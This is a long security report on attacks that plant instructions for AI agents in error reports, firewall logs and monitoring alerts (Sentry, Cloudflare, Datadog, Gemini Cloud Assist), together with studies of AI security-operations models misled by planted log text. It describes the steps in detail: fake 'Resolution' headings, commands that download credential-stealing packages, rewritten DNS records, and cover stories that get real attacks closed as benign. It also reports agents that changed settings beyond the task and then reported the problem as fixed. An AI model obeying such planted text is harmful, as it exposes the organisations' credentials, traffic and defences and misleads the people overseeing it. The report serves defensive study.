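Much of a modern website's code runs in the visitor's browser. If that code crashes, the company's server may have no record of it, so the browser sends a report straight to Sentry. The report includes a key called a Data Source Name (DSN), which identifies the project the report belongs to. Any visitor can find the key in the page's code, and Sentry cannot hide it because a person can copy whatever their browser can use.

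Sentry explains in *Data Source Name (DSN)* that DSN keys are safe to publish because they only allow people to submit new reports, not to read anything. It acknowledges that anyone can send a project "any information they want", but calls such abuse rare. In its help centre, Sentry tells customers that a visible key "is not considered a security vulnerability".

This was reasonable while only people read the reports. A stranger could fill a project with junk and waste the developers' time. In *How does Sentry prevent spammers?*, a thread on Sentry's forum, a reply said that nothing could prevent this automatically, but that it had caused no known practical problem. Developers had more trouble with genuine reports that nobody cared about, such as 6,000 crashes on Windows XP. A company that received junk could block the sender's address or change the key, although a website's new key is as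 visible as the old one.

A visitor to the online shop could write only a few tainted fields in its log. Someone with a DSN can write nearly the whole record of a crash that never happened, including the error message, the list of functions that were running, and the steps the user took beforehand.

### What the connector passes on to agents

Sentry provides an MCP connector that lets agents read its error reports. Beretta, Carlock and Pease explain that, in such connections generally, the model receives the user's request with a list of available tools and responds with a request to use one. Some programs then ask the user for permission. Here the user is agreeing only to let the agent read error reports, which sounds harmless. The connector then returns the reports to the model as text.

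mykmelez/sentry-mcp's *Security*, a copy of the connector's security document, lists several protections against prompt injection. The connector checks the format of the values it receives, accepts only approved Sentry addresses, and never executes commands that users supply. These measures all concern what goes into the connector. None of them checks the text of the error reports that come out. The connector indeed runs no commands, but a coding agent has its own command line, so it can read an outsider's text with one tool and act on it with another.

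The connector also requests permission to change issues, Sentry's name for groups of related errors. An agent needs this permission to mark a bug as fixed. An attacker who gained control of the agent could use it to close the false report, making developers less likely to notice the report.

The risk was known before Tenet's attack. In February 2026, the security company Snyk (2026) audited a different add-on that lets agents read Sentry. Snyk warned that the text of error reports could carry indirect instructions and rated the add-on a medium risk.

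### From a false report to a command

An attacker copies the key from a website and uses it to send Sentry one false report. The message is in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, tables and blocks of code. The connector's own output has a similar layout, so the attacker's headings look like Sentry's. The attacker recommends running a diagnostic command under the heading "Resolution".

Later, a developer makes a routine request for the agent to fix the unresolved errors. The agent fetches the reports and runs the recommended command. The command downloads a package from npm, a public collection of JavaScript programs, and runs it with the developer's permissions.

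The heading serves the same purpose as the line break in log injection. It makes an outsider's text look like advice from Sentry.

Tenet's package looked for cloud credentials, passwords for code storage and the addresses of private code. According to the essay *Agentjacking* (2026), the package told Tenet's server whether certain credential files existed. A criminal's package could have sent the contents of those files, and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* notes that such credentials can give access to a company's build systems and cloud servers.

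The attacker can't choose when the command runs, because the agent reads the report only when a developer asks it to look at errors. But the attack takes little effort to repeat. An attacker could send the same report to thousands of projects at once, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack also worked in automated cloud pipelines, where there may be nobody watching to question an odd command.

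Tenet also tried telling the agents to ignore untrusted data, and they still ran the command. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion: "You cannot fix this with a better prompt." The quotation doesn't include a success rate, so the instructions may have stopped some attacks but not all.

In the LogJack tests, by contrast, telling models to only report their findings worked well for nearly all of them. That instruction is easier to follow because the model doesn't have to decide which data to trust, but it is little help to a developer who wants the agent to fix the bug.

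### What the 85 percent measures

Tenet reported 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could use, more than 100 agents that acted on false reports, and a success rate of 85 percent. These figures measure different things, and accounts of the last two differ.

| Account | What the 85 percent refers to | What "more than 100" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News (2026) | Injected errors, across widely used coding assistants | Organisations tested |
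| *Agentjacking* | Attack attempts on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex | Agents tested |
| The Next Web | Controlled tests on the same three products | Not mentioned |
| Callahan | Controlled tests on Claude Code | Agents that acted on the errors, in a series of trials |

Anthropic makes Claude Code, OpenAI makes Codex, and Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In its own summary, Tenet reports that more than 100 agents acted on the errors, which supports Callahan's reading of that figure. Hackread and TechSpective (2026) report that these agents were at more than 100 organisations.

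The 85 percent is most likely the success rate in tests where Tenet could directly observe agents reading a false report. To calculate that rate, Tenet had to count failures, which it could hardly have done at other companies because its package contacted Tenet only if it ran. If nothing came back, an agent might have read the report and ignored it, or the company might not have had an agent.

Even if each of 100 agents belonged to a different one of the 2,388 listed organisations, they would represent only about 4 percent of the list, so the figure cannot be the share of those organisations that Tenet hijacked. The 4 percent isn't a success rate either, because the accounts don't give the number of organisations that received a false report and had an agent to read it.

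The 2,388 organisations' keys were public, as Sentry intends. The count doesn't measure how many organisations connected an agent to Sentry or let it run commands. Only 71 were in the Tranco ranking of the million most popular websites.

Neither The Hacker News nor Callahan gives the number of attempts or the versions of the models. The number of attempts affects how precisely the success rate is known. If the agents ran the command in 17 of 20 independent attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 62 to 97 percent. With 85 successes in 100, the range would be about 76 to 91 percent. The rate also depends on the agents' settings, since a developer who has to approve each command can refuse.

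A rate of 85 percent is believable, though, because Fu and colleagues measured even higher rates when planted text arrived in a service's reply. Sentry's documentation confirms that outsiders can submit whatever they like. The attack's basic mechanism therefore has support beyond Tenet's account, but the figures come only from Tenet.

Tenet has a commercial interest in its claims about the attack because it sells protection that works inside running agents. Riley (2026), in *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*, reported the company's launch on 17 June, eight days after the date on its post about the attack. The post describes the attack as "invisible to every security control" and concludes that it can be caught only in the running agent.

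That claim is too strong. Tenet also released free settings for Cursor and Claude Code. According to Forkast, these settings protect mainly by limiting the agent to a list of approved network addresses. This blocks both the package download and the package's message to the attacker. Many companies could apply a similar restriction with an ordinary firewall.

### Testing on other organisations' machines

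Tenet's code ran on computers belonging to other organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion and, according to The Next Web, a cloud security vendor. Hackread and The Hacker News describe the testing as controlled, but neither says that the organisations had agreed to it. Hackread reports that Tenet notified Sentry on 3 June but does not mention any notice to the affected organisations.

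Tenet writes that it used only public Sentry interfaces and breached nothing. That is a fair description of how the false reports reached Sentry, but not of what followed, which Tenet calls hijacking in the same post. Running code on somebody's computer without permission can be a crime even if the code does no damage.

The best argument for Tenet's field test is that a laboratory could not have produced the same evidence. AIOpsDoom showed that agents accept false diagnoses, but not that companies give such agents enough freedom for this to matter. Tenet found more than 100 agents with enough freedom to run a stranger's program.

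But Tenet could have learned much of this from companies that volunteered. If it did test without consent, it could at least have used a package that reported only that it had run. The experiment didn't require looking for credentials, since developers' computers are well known to often hold some. A company that noticed the package would also have had to assume a real break-in and replace its passwords and keys. Researchers who scanned the internet for Log4Shell caused similar confusion.

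Hackread reports that the validation period ended on 17 June, two weeks after Tenet told Sentry and eight days after the date on Tenet's post. If this is right, the tests may have continued after the method was public.

There seems to be no documented case of criminals using false Sentry reports in this way, though a victim might not notice such an attack, because agents routinely install packages. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites the security company Check Point as finding that its detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 percent of all the prompts it observed. Those figures cover every kind of indirect injection and predate Tenet's post, so they show growing interest in the general method rather than use of this attack.

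### Could Sentry have fixed it?

According to Tenet, Sentry acknowledged the problem on the day it received the report but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's tests. An attacker can avoid such a filter by changing the text, as attackers did to get past firewall rules against Log4Shell.

The essay *Agentjacking* notes that Tenet was the only source for this reply and that Sentry had made no statement of its own. In October 2026, Sentry's documentation still described public keys as safe and their abuse as rare. The guide *Sentry MCP* describes the connector as "primarily designed for human-in-the-loop coding agents", so Sentry expects a person to supervise the agent.

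Sentry is right that a tracker can't reliably recognise false reports, because users can read any secret stored in their browser and a real crash can produce almost any text. Sentry could do more for reports from a company's own servers, where secrets can be kept from visitors. DSNs used to have a secret part, but Sentry now calls it "effectively deprecated". A secret key for servers would let the tracker mark which reports came from a sender that held it, though those reports could still contain text written by a visitor.

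Darinor's *Agentjacking* (2026) argues that the weakness lies where three trusted components meet, and that no vendor is responsible for that junction. But if those components are the tracker, the connector and the agent, Sentry makes the first two. The connector could encode Markdown in outsiders' text so that a fake heading no longer looked like one of Sentry's. It could also label each field with who can write to it, or return fields such as the time and error type first and the free text only on request.

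These changes would make it harder to pass off an attacker's advice as Sentry's, without changing the public key or the reports themselves. None of them would stop a model from accepting a false explanation in plain text, as the agents did in the AIOpsDoom trials. "Technically not defensible" is therefore a reasonable answer to a demand for complete protection, but it doesn't justify filtering for a single string and changing nothing else.

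### What agent makers and users can do

The strongest argument for Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor to act is that Sentry is one of many sources through which an outsider's text can reach an agent. The Next Web mentions support tickets, reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, and documentation. Callahan cites reports of the same pattern in Datadog and PagerDuty, which handle monitoring and alerts, and in Jira, which tracks work. Each of these companies could improve its own connector, but the agent is what reads the text and runs commands. Neither The Hacker News nor The Next Web reports a response from the three agent makers.

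An agent's maker can separate planning from reading untrusted data. The essay *Agentjacking* describes CaMeL, a research prototype that Google DeepMind proposed in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and plans which tools to use. Another reads the untrusted data but can't use any tools. A conventional program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks whether the rules allow the next step to use it. Such a system could block a command copied from an error report.

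This design is hard to use for debugging, because the right repair depends on what the report contains. A planning model that never sees the report can't choose which file to change, but if it plans from a summary of the report, a false diagnosis may influence the plan. The rules can still forbid particular actions, such as installing a package that only the report mentioned.

Users can limit the damage through their own settings. Tenet's free configuration requires approval for every command, blocks access to folders where credentials are commonly stored, and limits network access. It also includes an instruction to treat tool output as untrusted, though Tenet found that such instructions fail on their own. Forkast notes that the configuration covers only Cursor and Claude Code and doesn't prevent the injection itself.

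Developers install packages constantly, so many will want the network limit to allow npm, and a malicious package there could then reach the computer. The list of allowed servers would still block messages to an unknown server. But the essay *Agentjacking* describes a different attack, by OASIS Security, in which Claude uploaded stolen information through Anthropic's own file service. A developer who uses Claude can't simply block Anthropic's servers.

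Approval works only if the developer recognises the command as suspicious. A diagnostic command looks normal when the task is to diagnose an error, and people who approve dozens of commands a day stop reading them closely. The approval prompt would be more useful if it showed that the package name came from an error report and appeared nowhere in the company's code.

Automatic checks also have to run at the right moment. Vaughan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, offers Codex users a script that runs before each call to Sentry's tools and looks for suspicious commands. The script can check only the agent's request to Sentry, because the error report hasn't arrived yet. To catch this attack, it would have to examine Sentry's reply or the command the agent is about to run afterwards.

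A simpler precaution is to choose which reports the agent can read. Sentry recommends separate projects, with separate keys, for a program's browser and server code, so that each team sees its own errors. The server's key doesn't have to appear in any web page. If the agent reads only the server's project, an outsider will find it harder to send it a false report.

This precaution has gaps too. A reply in *DSN private/public*, another thread on Sentry's forum, told developers they could safely keep DSNs in their code, and attackers can search public code for them. A visitor can also still put text into a genuine server error, as with the shop's postcode field. And the agent loses access to browser crashes, which are the reason for having a public key.

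## Firewall logs and alerts that carried instructions to AI agents

A firewall's log can carry an attack, even though the firewall writes it. This makes the log look more trustworthy than Sentry's error reports, which anyone can submit. Barak Sternberg, Nevo Poran and Ron Bobrov of Tenet Security demonstrated attacks through Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry on 9 August 2026 at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, under the name "Ghostjacking". In each attack, an AI agent read text that an outsider had placed in the monitoring data, then used its own permissions to do what the text recommended.

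### Cloudflare and the blocked request

Many websites receive their traffic through Cloudflare, whose web application firewall checks each request for signs of an attack. If a request matches a rule, the firewall refuses it with status code 403 and logs it, including the browser name. Cloudflare also manages many customers' DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find a domain's machines.

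SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the demonstration. The attacker sent a request that the firewall would block, with planted text as the browser name. The text imitated a security scanner's report of a problem with the domain's DNS records. A user later asked an agent in Cursor to review the log. The agent had one connector for reading Cloudflare's data and another for changing settings. To fix the supposed problem, it changed the A record, which holds the domain's network address, and added a CNAME record, which makes one name an alias for another. The attacker could then receive the company's web traffic and email.

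The agent also reported the matter as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. This makes the attack harder to notice. The analyst asked for a review and was told that the agent had found and fixed a problem, so the analyst had little reason to look again.

Other security tools had nothing to detect either. Le Fil IA's *La faille de sécurité d'un agent IA ayant détourné le DNS* (2026) points out that the agent made every call with valid credentials that the company had given it. The agent ran no malicious program and contacted no unknown server. A list of approved network addresses would have stopped the package download in Tenet's June attack on Sentry users, but it would not have helped here, because the agent has to contact Cloudflare to do its job.

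An investigation could also be difficult. In IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), the security adviser Jeff Brown warns of "attribution collapse". If an agent changes DNS settings using an employee's credentials, the company's records attribute the change to the employee. The company then has to work out whether the employee, the agent or an outsider was responsible, and may not have the evidence to do so.

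### Why a correct block delivered the attack

In Tenet's demonstration, the firewall correctly blocked the request, so it never reached the website. But the firewall also copied the request into the log, where the agent read it. Log4Shell created the same problem in 2021, when Cloudflare's records of blocked requests could endanger the software that customers used to process them.

The block even helped the attacker. In Tenet's words, "that block is what carries the attack in". A busy website may receive millions of ordinary requests a day, and nobody reads them one by one, but blocked requests go into a much shorter list that analysts examine for signs of an attack. An attacker who wants an agent to read some text therefore has good reason to get the request blocked, and can easily do so by copying one of the many well-known attack patterns that firewalls recognise. Stricter firewall rules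 would not prevent this, since they would put more requests on the list.

Checking that the log is authentic doesn't help either. A digital signature could prove that Cloudflare wrote the entry and that nobody altered it, but the attacker put the false scanner finding in the browser name, which the firewall recorded exactly as it was sent.

Cloudflare could protect its customers' log software from Log4Shell by altering the attack pattern in the logs, because that attack needed a particular sequence of characters. An attacker can word an imitation of a scanner's report in many ways, so it has no fixed sequence to alter. Cloudflare could instead hide the whole browser name from agents, as AIOpsShield does with tainted fields, but the agents would lose some useful evidence. The browser name often identifies an attack tool, and it can help an analyst tell an attack from a customer the firewall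 blocked by mistake.

### How reliable was the attack?

Tenet reports that the Cloudflare attack worked 9 times out of 10 with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the configuration Cloudflare recommends. The live demonstration used Cursor. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 percent to nearly 100 percent.

In LogJack, by contrast, the same model never ran the planted command in 160 attempts. Among other differences between the tests, LogJack placed explicit commands in its logs, while Tenet's text described a security problem for the agent to resolve. Claude Code also adds its own instructions and tools, which may affect how the model responds.

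Another likely reason is that Tenet could adapt its text to the target. SecurityWeek describes a laboratory test in which Tenet used one AI session to attack another, with memory off so that neither had information about the other. Each refusal revealed what wording the target would accept, and the attacking session revised the text until the target carried out the attack. SecurityWeek doesn't connect this test to a particular platform, so the test may not explain the result on Cloudflare.

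Real attackers could prepare in the same way. An outsider who plants text in a company's log usually can't see how the company's agent reacts, but can subscribe to the same agent and practise on it in private. Tests that use a fixed set of texts, like LogJack's, therefore probably underestimate what a determined attacker can achieve. The attacker still has to guess which connectors, permissions and extra instructions the victim's agent has.

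Estimates of how many companies are exposed vary widely. Tenet found at least 48 organisations, including six in the Fortune 500, with a Cloudflare setup that SC Media calls "potentially susceptible". Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens with the claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. That claim seems to count all customers as vulnerable. The same article reports that 42 percent of Fortune 500 companies use Cloudflare and 48 percent use Datadog, but a customer is exposed only if an agent can both read the logs and act on them.

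Callahan (2026) reports in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that about 27 percent of the Fortune 1000 were exposed through Cloudflare's connectors alone. That would be about 270 companies, which is hard to reconcile with Tenet's count of 48 organisations. The lower figure is the better estimate, though it doesn't show how many of the 48 let an agent change DNS records without approval.

### Datadog and the false alert

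Datadog is a monitoring service that collects logs and metrics from its customers' systems. Websites that use it can include a key called a client token in their pages so that visitors' browsers can send error records to Datadog. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these tokens, some in the code of web pages and others in response headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page.

The tokens, like Sentry's public keys, cannot stay secret, though SC Media describes them as leaked. The count also doesn't measure how many of the companies let an agent read the records and run commands, which Tenet's attack requires.

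With a token, an attacker can submit a log entry about an error that never happened, along with a recommended fix. In Tenet's demonstration, an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors. The agent read the false entry and ran the recommended command, which downloaded a malicious package. The package stole cloud credentials and other secrets from the agent's environment. SC Media and SecurityWeek give no success rate for this attack.

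SecurityWeek calls the planted record a fake "urgent diagnostic" alert, while SC Media calls it a log entry. A real alert comes from a rule the customer's engineers wrote, but anyone with a token can put the word "urgent" in a log entry. An agent that receives both alerts and log entries as text could easily confuse them.

The credential theft could be harder to repair than the DNS change. An administrator who notices a wrong DNS record can correct it in minutes, although copies of it may persist elsewhere for a while. Stolen credentials keep working until they expire or the company replaces them, and the company first has to find out which ones the package read. Infosecurity Magazine adds that attackers could leave backdoors in the agent's configuration, memory and tools. These could remain after someone deletes the false log entry.

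### Sentry's assistant as a go-between

In Tenet's June attack on Sentry users, the coding agent read the false error report directly. In the August version, Sentry's own AI assistant, Seer, read it first. When an agent in Cursor called Sentry's connector, Seer analysed the false report and returned the attacker's fix as its own finding. The Cursor agent accepted the finding and ran the malicious package. Tenet calls this "agent-to-agent lateral movement", after the security term for an intruder moving from one machine to another inside a network.

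The extra step hides where the fix came from. In the original report, the fix appears in a field that any outsider can fill in, so a careful developer, or a program that tracks the origin of each field, could treat it with suspicion. Seer's analysis is a new text that Seer wrote. Labeling Sentry as the source would be accurate, but it would not show that one recommendation in the analysis came from an outsider.

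When Seer summarises a false report, it can also remove clues that the report is false, such as a heading or instructions where an error message should be. The report's advice can then appear in ordinary technical prose, where a developer expects to find advice. Detectors that look for planted instructions already missed most of the false diagnoses in the AIOpsDoom tests, and a legitimate product's summary would give them even less to detect.

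A coding agent that reads both the report and Seer's analysis could also mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. They recommend the same fix because Seer took it from the report, which the attacker wrote. Adding more AI systems to check the diagnosis would not help if they all relied on the same report.

The attack is a confused deputy problem split between two programs. Seer only made the attacker's command look credible, while the coding agent had permission to run it. A company that checked only Seer's permissions would miss the danger, because Seer didn't run the command.

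One remedy is to treat anything a model writes after reading outsiders' text as if an outsider had written it. This would be safe but not very practical, because almost any error report can contain such text. Nearly all of Seer's analyses would carry the same warning, and developers would soon learn to ignore it.

Having Seer link each recommendation to its supporting record would be more useful, because a program could then stop the agent from installing a package named only in a field that outsiders can write to. The software around Seer would have to verify these links.

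### Google's Gemini Cloud Assist

More than a year earlier, the security software company Tenable had found a less powerful version of the Cloudflare attack. It targeted Gemini Cloud Assist, an AI assistant that explains logs to Google's cloud customers. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes how researchers set up a small cloud program as a mock victim and sent it a request with planted text as the browser name. Google's logging service recorded the text. When the researchers, acting as the customer, asked Gemini about the log, its summary included the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page, which imitates a real login page to steal passwords.

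The planted text began with punctuation that appeared to close the browser-name field, so the model read the rest as if it were outside the log entry. Attackers can similarly use a line break to forge a new entry in a text log. Google's interface also made the attack hard to spot because it hid the full log entry unless the customer opened an extra panel.

A general question, such as why a website was failing for some users, could lead Gemini to read the planted entry even if the customer hadn't selected it. The attacker needed no account and could send the same text to many public services at once.

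Tenable also described a more serious attack that it did not demonstrate. Gemini had permission to look up a customer's cloud resources, so an attacker might have used planted text to instruct it to search for badly configured permissions and put the results in a link. If the customer clicked the link, the results would go to the attacker.

Google fixed the flaw by no longer showing clickable links in log summaries. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), Google received the report on 19 December 2024, confirmed the problem two weeks later, and announced the fix on 5 March 2025. It also paid a reward to Tenable, which rated the flaw as medium risk.

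This fix limits what planted text can do but doesn't stop it from influencing the model. Gemini could still include a false statement or a web address in its summary, and a customer could still copy the address into a browser. The fix makes sense for an assistant that mainly writes summaries, because the demonstrated attack depended on someone clicking a link. It would not stop the Cloudflare attack, in which the agent changed the DNS records itself.

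Google was also better able to fix the problem, because it controlled the log store, the model and the screen that displayed the summary. In Tenet's demonstrations on Cloudflare and Datadog, the monitoring service and the agent came from different companies, and the customer had connected them.

### The platforms' replies

Tenet reported its findings to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June 2026. Tenet says that before the talk, the companies had fixed what they could and acknowledged that they could not close the underlying gap at their end. SC Media, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine do not quote any of the three companies, so Tenet is the only source for these replies. Sentry gave the most specific response in June, when it filtered one string and declined a deeper fix.

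Tenet's talk also covered an ordinary bug, which Anthropic fixed before the talk. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's program for using Claude on a computer, limits which servers Claude can contact when it analyses a document. Tenet found that an attacker could take an access token from their own, less restricted setup and hide it in a document. Claude Desktop accepted the token, which allowed data to leave the computer. The three log attacks involved no comparable bug, because each service recorded and returned the text as its makers intended.

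The platforms could still do more than filter individual strings. Datadog could mark records that arrive with a public token, so that an agent's software could treat them differently from records sent by the customer's own servers. Cloudflare has more control because it supplies both the log and the interface the agent uses to change DNS records. It could, for example, require a person to confirm those changes.

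The evidence for the attacks comes from Tenet, which sells protection against them. *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, a page by another security vendor, PointGuard AI, notes that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests. Tenet's results therefore show that the attacks can work, but not how often they would succeed against companies with different agents and settings. Tenet also suggests that the same weakness exists where agents connect the log service Splunk to a system that builds software, or connect Datadog to Kubernetes. That is plausible, but the accounts of the talk don't mention a demonstration of either.

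Google's confirmation of the Gemini flaw independently supports Tenet's claim that text in a browser name can pass through a log and influence a model. It doesn't support the 90 percent success rate or show how readily an agent would change a company's DNS records.

Cloudflare (2026) has since described a more cautious design for its own security service, Managed Defense. In this design, conventional software collects the evidence about an alert, AI agents analyse it, and human analysts receive the agents' recommendations. The model therefore cannot choose freely what to collect, and a person makes the decision. The evidence may still include text that an attacker wrote, so the analyst needs to see which parts of a recommendation depend on that text.

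## AI security analysts that read logs written by attackers

Analysts who receive recommendations from AI agents usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and decides which alerts are real and how to respond. A large organisation's systems produce millions of log entries a day, according to *NLLog* (2026). Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, who placed two researchers in a SOC for six months, describe the job as high-stress and time-critical.

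Security operations centres use language models for three main tasks. A model may label an event or alert, for example as benign, suspicious or malicious. It may summarise an incident, so that an analyst can read a paragraph instead of hundreds of log lines. It may also recommend a response, such as disconnecting a computer.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) illustrates how much work a model can save. In a simulated company, 422,509 events a day led to 106 alerts. Conventional software sent 21 severe alerts straight to the analysts and the other 85 to Gemini 4, Google's current model. Gemini 4 closed 59 of these as harmless, with no further review planned, which left the analysts with 47 alerts to read.

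### Stopping a response that should happen

The attacks described so far made software take actions it should not have taken, but an outsider breaking in may want the centre to do nothing. The request that carries the attack can also carry text that leads a model to label the request benign. The attacker doesn't have to trigger an action or guess which tools the model has.

Suppressing an alert is also harder to notice than triggering a false one. A locked-out office, a large bill or a changed DNS record will eventually lead somebody to investigate, but a wrongly closed alert looks like the ones the model closed correctly. Requiring human approval only for actions doesn't help, because closing an alert leaves no action to approve.

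Planted text can also lead analysts to investigate the wrong machine. A tester at the security company LevelBlue tried to log in to a Windows machine with instructions in the username and domain fields. The tester had read that usernames were limited to 20 characters, but Windows logged all 120 entered in each field. When a language model summarised the failed login, it replaced the source computer's name and address with those of a payroll machine. Analysts might then have examined the payroll machine while the attack continued elsewhere. The test reported only a single response from an unnamed model. Microsoft did not think the long fields needed an immediate fix. Seymour's poster *Poisoning the SOC*, shown at DEF CON in 2026, lists both suppressed detections and decoy investigations among the effects of planted text.

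### Four kinds of planted text

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested all three tasks on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each task they generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as guessing passwords or inserting commands into a database query. They added text to one attacker-controlled field in each malicious entry, such as the browser name, the page address or the attempted username.

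The text was of four kinds:

- a plain command to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, as if a senior member of the security team had already cleared the event
- an imitation of the log's own structure, which appeared to end the entry and add an official verdict
- a command made to look like encoded data

They tested each kind of text with no defence and with each of three defences. The first used markers to separate the fields, and the model's instructions described the fields' contents as untrusted data. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The third kept the markers but not the filter, and restricted the model's answer to a few fixed labels or pre-written sentences. Four kinds of text, four levels of defence and three tasks make 48 conditions.

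Plain commands never got a malicious event labelled benign. They corrupted at most 15 percent of summaries and 9 percent of recommendations. Commands disguised as encoded data failed at every task. The table shows how often the other two kinds succeeded.

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and filter | Marked fields and restricted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
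| Labels | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Labels | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summaries | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summaries | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendations | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendations | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The model recognised the attack in every entry that contained a disguised command, which provides a rough control. Its errors with false authority and imitated structure therefore probably came from the planted text rather than from difficulty reading the logs. However, an odd-looking command may itself have made the entry seem more suspicious.

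Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a program that imitated an AI analyst, using success rates from earlier research. It predicted that plain commands would get 92 percent of malicious events labelled benign, but the real figure was zero. A centre that tests its model only with plain commands could therefore conclude that the model is safe when a false claim of authority would still work.

Across all conditions, the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6 percent with no defence to 11.8 percent with restricted answers. These averages understate how effective the attacks can be, because half of the conditions used text that rarely or never worked. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from about 50 percent to 24 percent. An attacker would also choose the text that works better for each task, and even with restricted answers, that text succeeded against 33 percent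 of labels, 38 percent of summaries and 20 percent of recommendations.

### Why restricting the answers gave mixed results

False authority succeeded against 15 percent of labels when the researchers marked the fields, and against 33 percent when they also restricted the answers. With 120 malicious events in each condition, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having only two answers to choose from made the model more likely to answer "benign" once it had treated the false claim as true. But they permitted three labels, including "suspicious", which the model could have used for uncertain cases. The cause of the increase is therefore unclear.

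Restricting the model's answers didn't prevent the attack because the restriction takes effect after the model has read the planted text. The attacker only needs the model to answer "benign", which has to be permitted so that the model can clear harmless events. Restricted answers are a better defence when the attacker needs the model to write something unusual. For example, they would have stopped the phishing link in Gemini's log summaries, because no pre-written sentence would contain it.

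Marking the fields also gave uneven protection. It cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on labels from 68 to 15 percent, but made no difference to imitated-structure attacks on labels. Imitated structure also still corrupted 75 percent of summaries. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect from a related method of marking untrusted text, which reduced unsafe actions by network-operations agents from 82.5 to 18.3 percent of attacks on three small open models. Checking each proposed change against a trusted record of approvals prevented unsafe actions in all 240 attacks. That kind of check can't be applied to a suppressed alert, because the model proposes no change.

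The keyword filter may also do some harm. Plain commands corrupted 5 percent of summaries with marked fields alone and 15 percent with the filter added, possibly because the filter removed some evidence of the attack along with the command. AIOpsShield, which hides outsiders' text altogether, would remove much more of that evidence.

### Summaries that leave out the attack

A centre that checks only for malicious events the model has called benign would miss nearly all the corrupted summaries. Pandey and Bhujang found that, with no defence, imitated structure corrupted 96 percent of summaries, but none of these explicitly labelled the attack benign. Instead, they left out the attack, described it in milder terms or concluded that nothing needed to be done.

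The paper's count of labels may miss some verdicts. Its printed example describes an attack on a database as routine traffic "classified as benign", but its results show no benign labels for that kind of text under any defence. A program that looks for labels could also miss a verdict written in an ordinary sentence.

A better check would compare the summary with the log. If a conventional rule has recognised a database attack in an entry, software can test whether the summary mentions it. This works only for attacks that the rules recognise, and a summary can mention an attack while making it sound trivial. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model name the fields behind any benign verdict. An analyst could then see if the verdict rested on text the attacker had written, such as a browser name.

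Wrong recommendations were less common, at no more than 39 percent, but their effect is more direct because an analyst who followed one would take no action against a real attack.

### Tests on stronger models and larger sets of logs

The experiment tested one small, old model with no tools on artificial logs. The model read one entry at a time, and the attacker could not revise the text after a failure. Some of these limits make the attack look easier than it would be in practice, and others harder.

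*The blind sentinel*, by Emerging Evaluations Project, found in 2,250 runs on five small open models that a planted log entry worked less often when the store held more entries. Each model summarised entries that a search tool had selected, and the attack succeeded if the summary gave the attacker's email address as a contact. With 10 entries in the store, one of them planted, the attack succeeded in 60.4 percent of runs. With 50, the planted entry reached the model every time but never worked. With 100, the search tool didn't select it. A large store gives a security centre only limited protection, though, because an analyst investigating an incident usually narrows the search to a few suspicious entries, and the attacker's are likely to be among them.

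*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in production use on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained planted text. The attacks were meant to hide activity, create false alarms, leak information or take over the model's output. Without defences, they succeeded 83.4 percent of the time on average. Attacks that split the text across several entries, to get past filters that examine one entry at a time, succeeded 76.4 percent of the time. Combining input filters, stricter instructions and output checks cut successful attacks by 90.4 percent, but 8.4 percent of attacks still worked.

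The most recent test used Gemini 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model. Canale first added fixed commands to fields that an attacker could write. These commands never led Gemini 4 to close an alert, and they made it more likely to classify the event as malicious. Canale then had another AI model write the text and revise it after each verdict. The texts that worked were cover stories without instructions. They gave an ordinary reason for the activity, such as approved maintenance or a routine health check.

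| Model | Attacks closed without planted text | Others closed after one cover story | Others closed after repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19 of 46 | 22% | 56% (eight tries) |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 17% | 17% (four tries) |

The 17 percent figure for Gemini 4 comes from 4 of 24 attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 37 percent. The test used only Flash-Lite as the attacker, and a stronger model might write better stories. On the other hand, a real intruder rarely learns whether a security operations centre has closed an alert.

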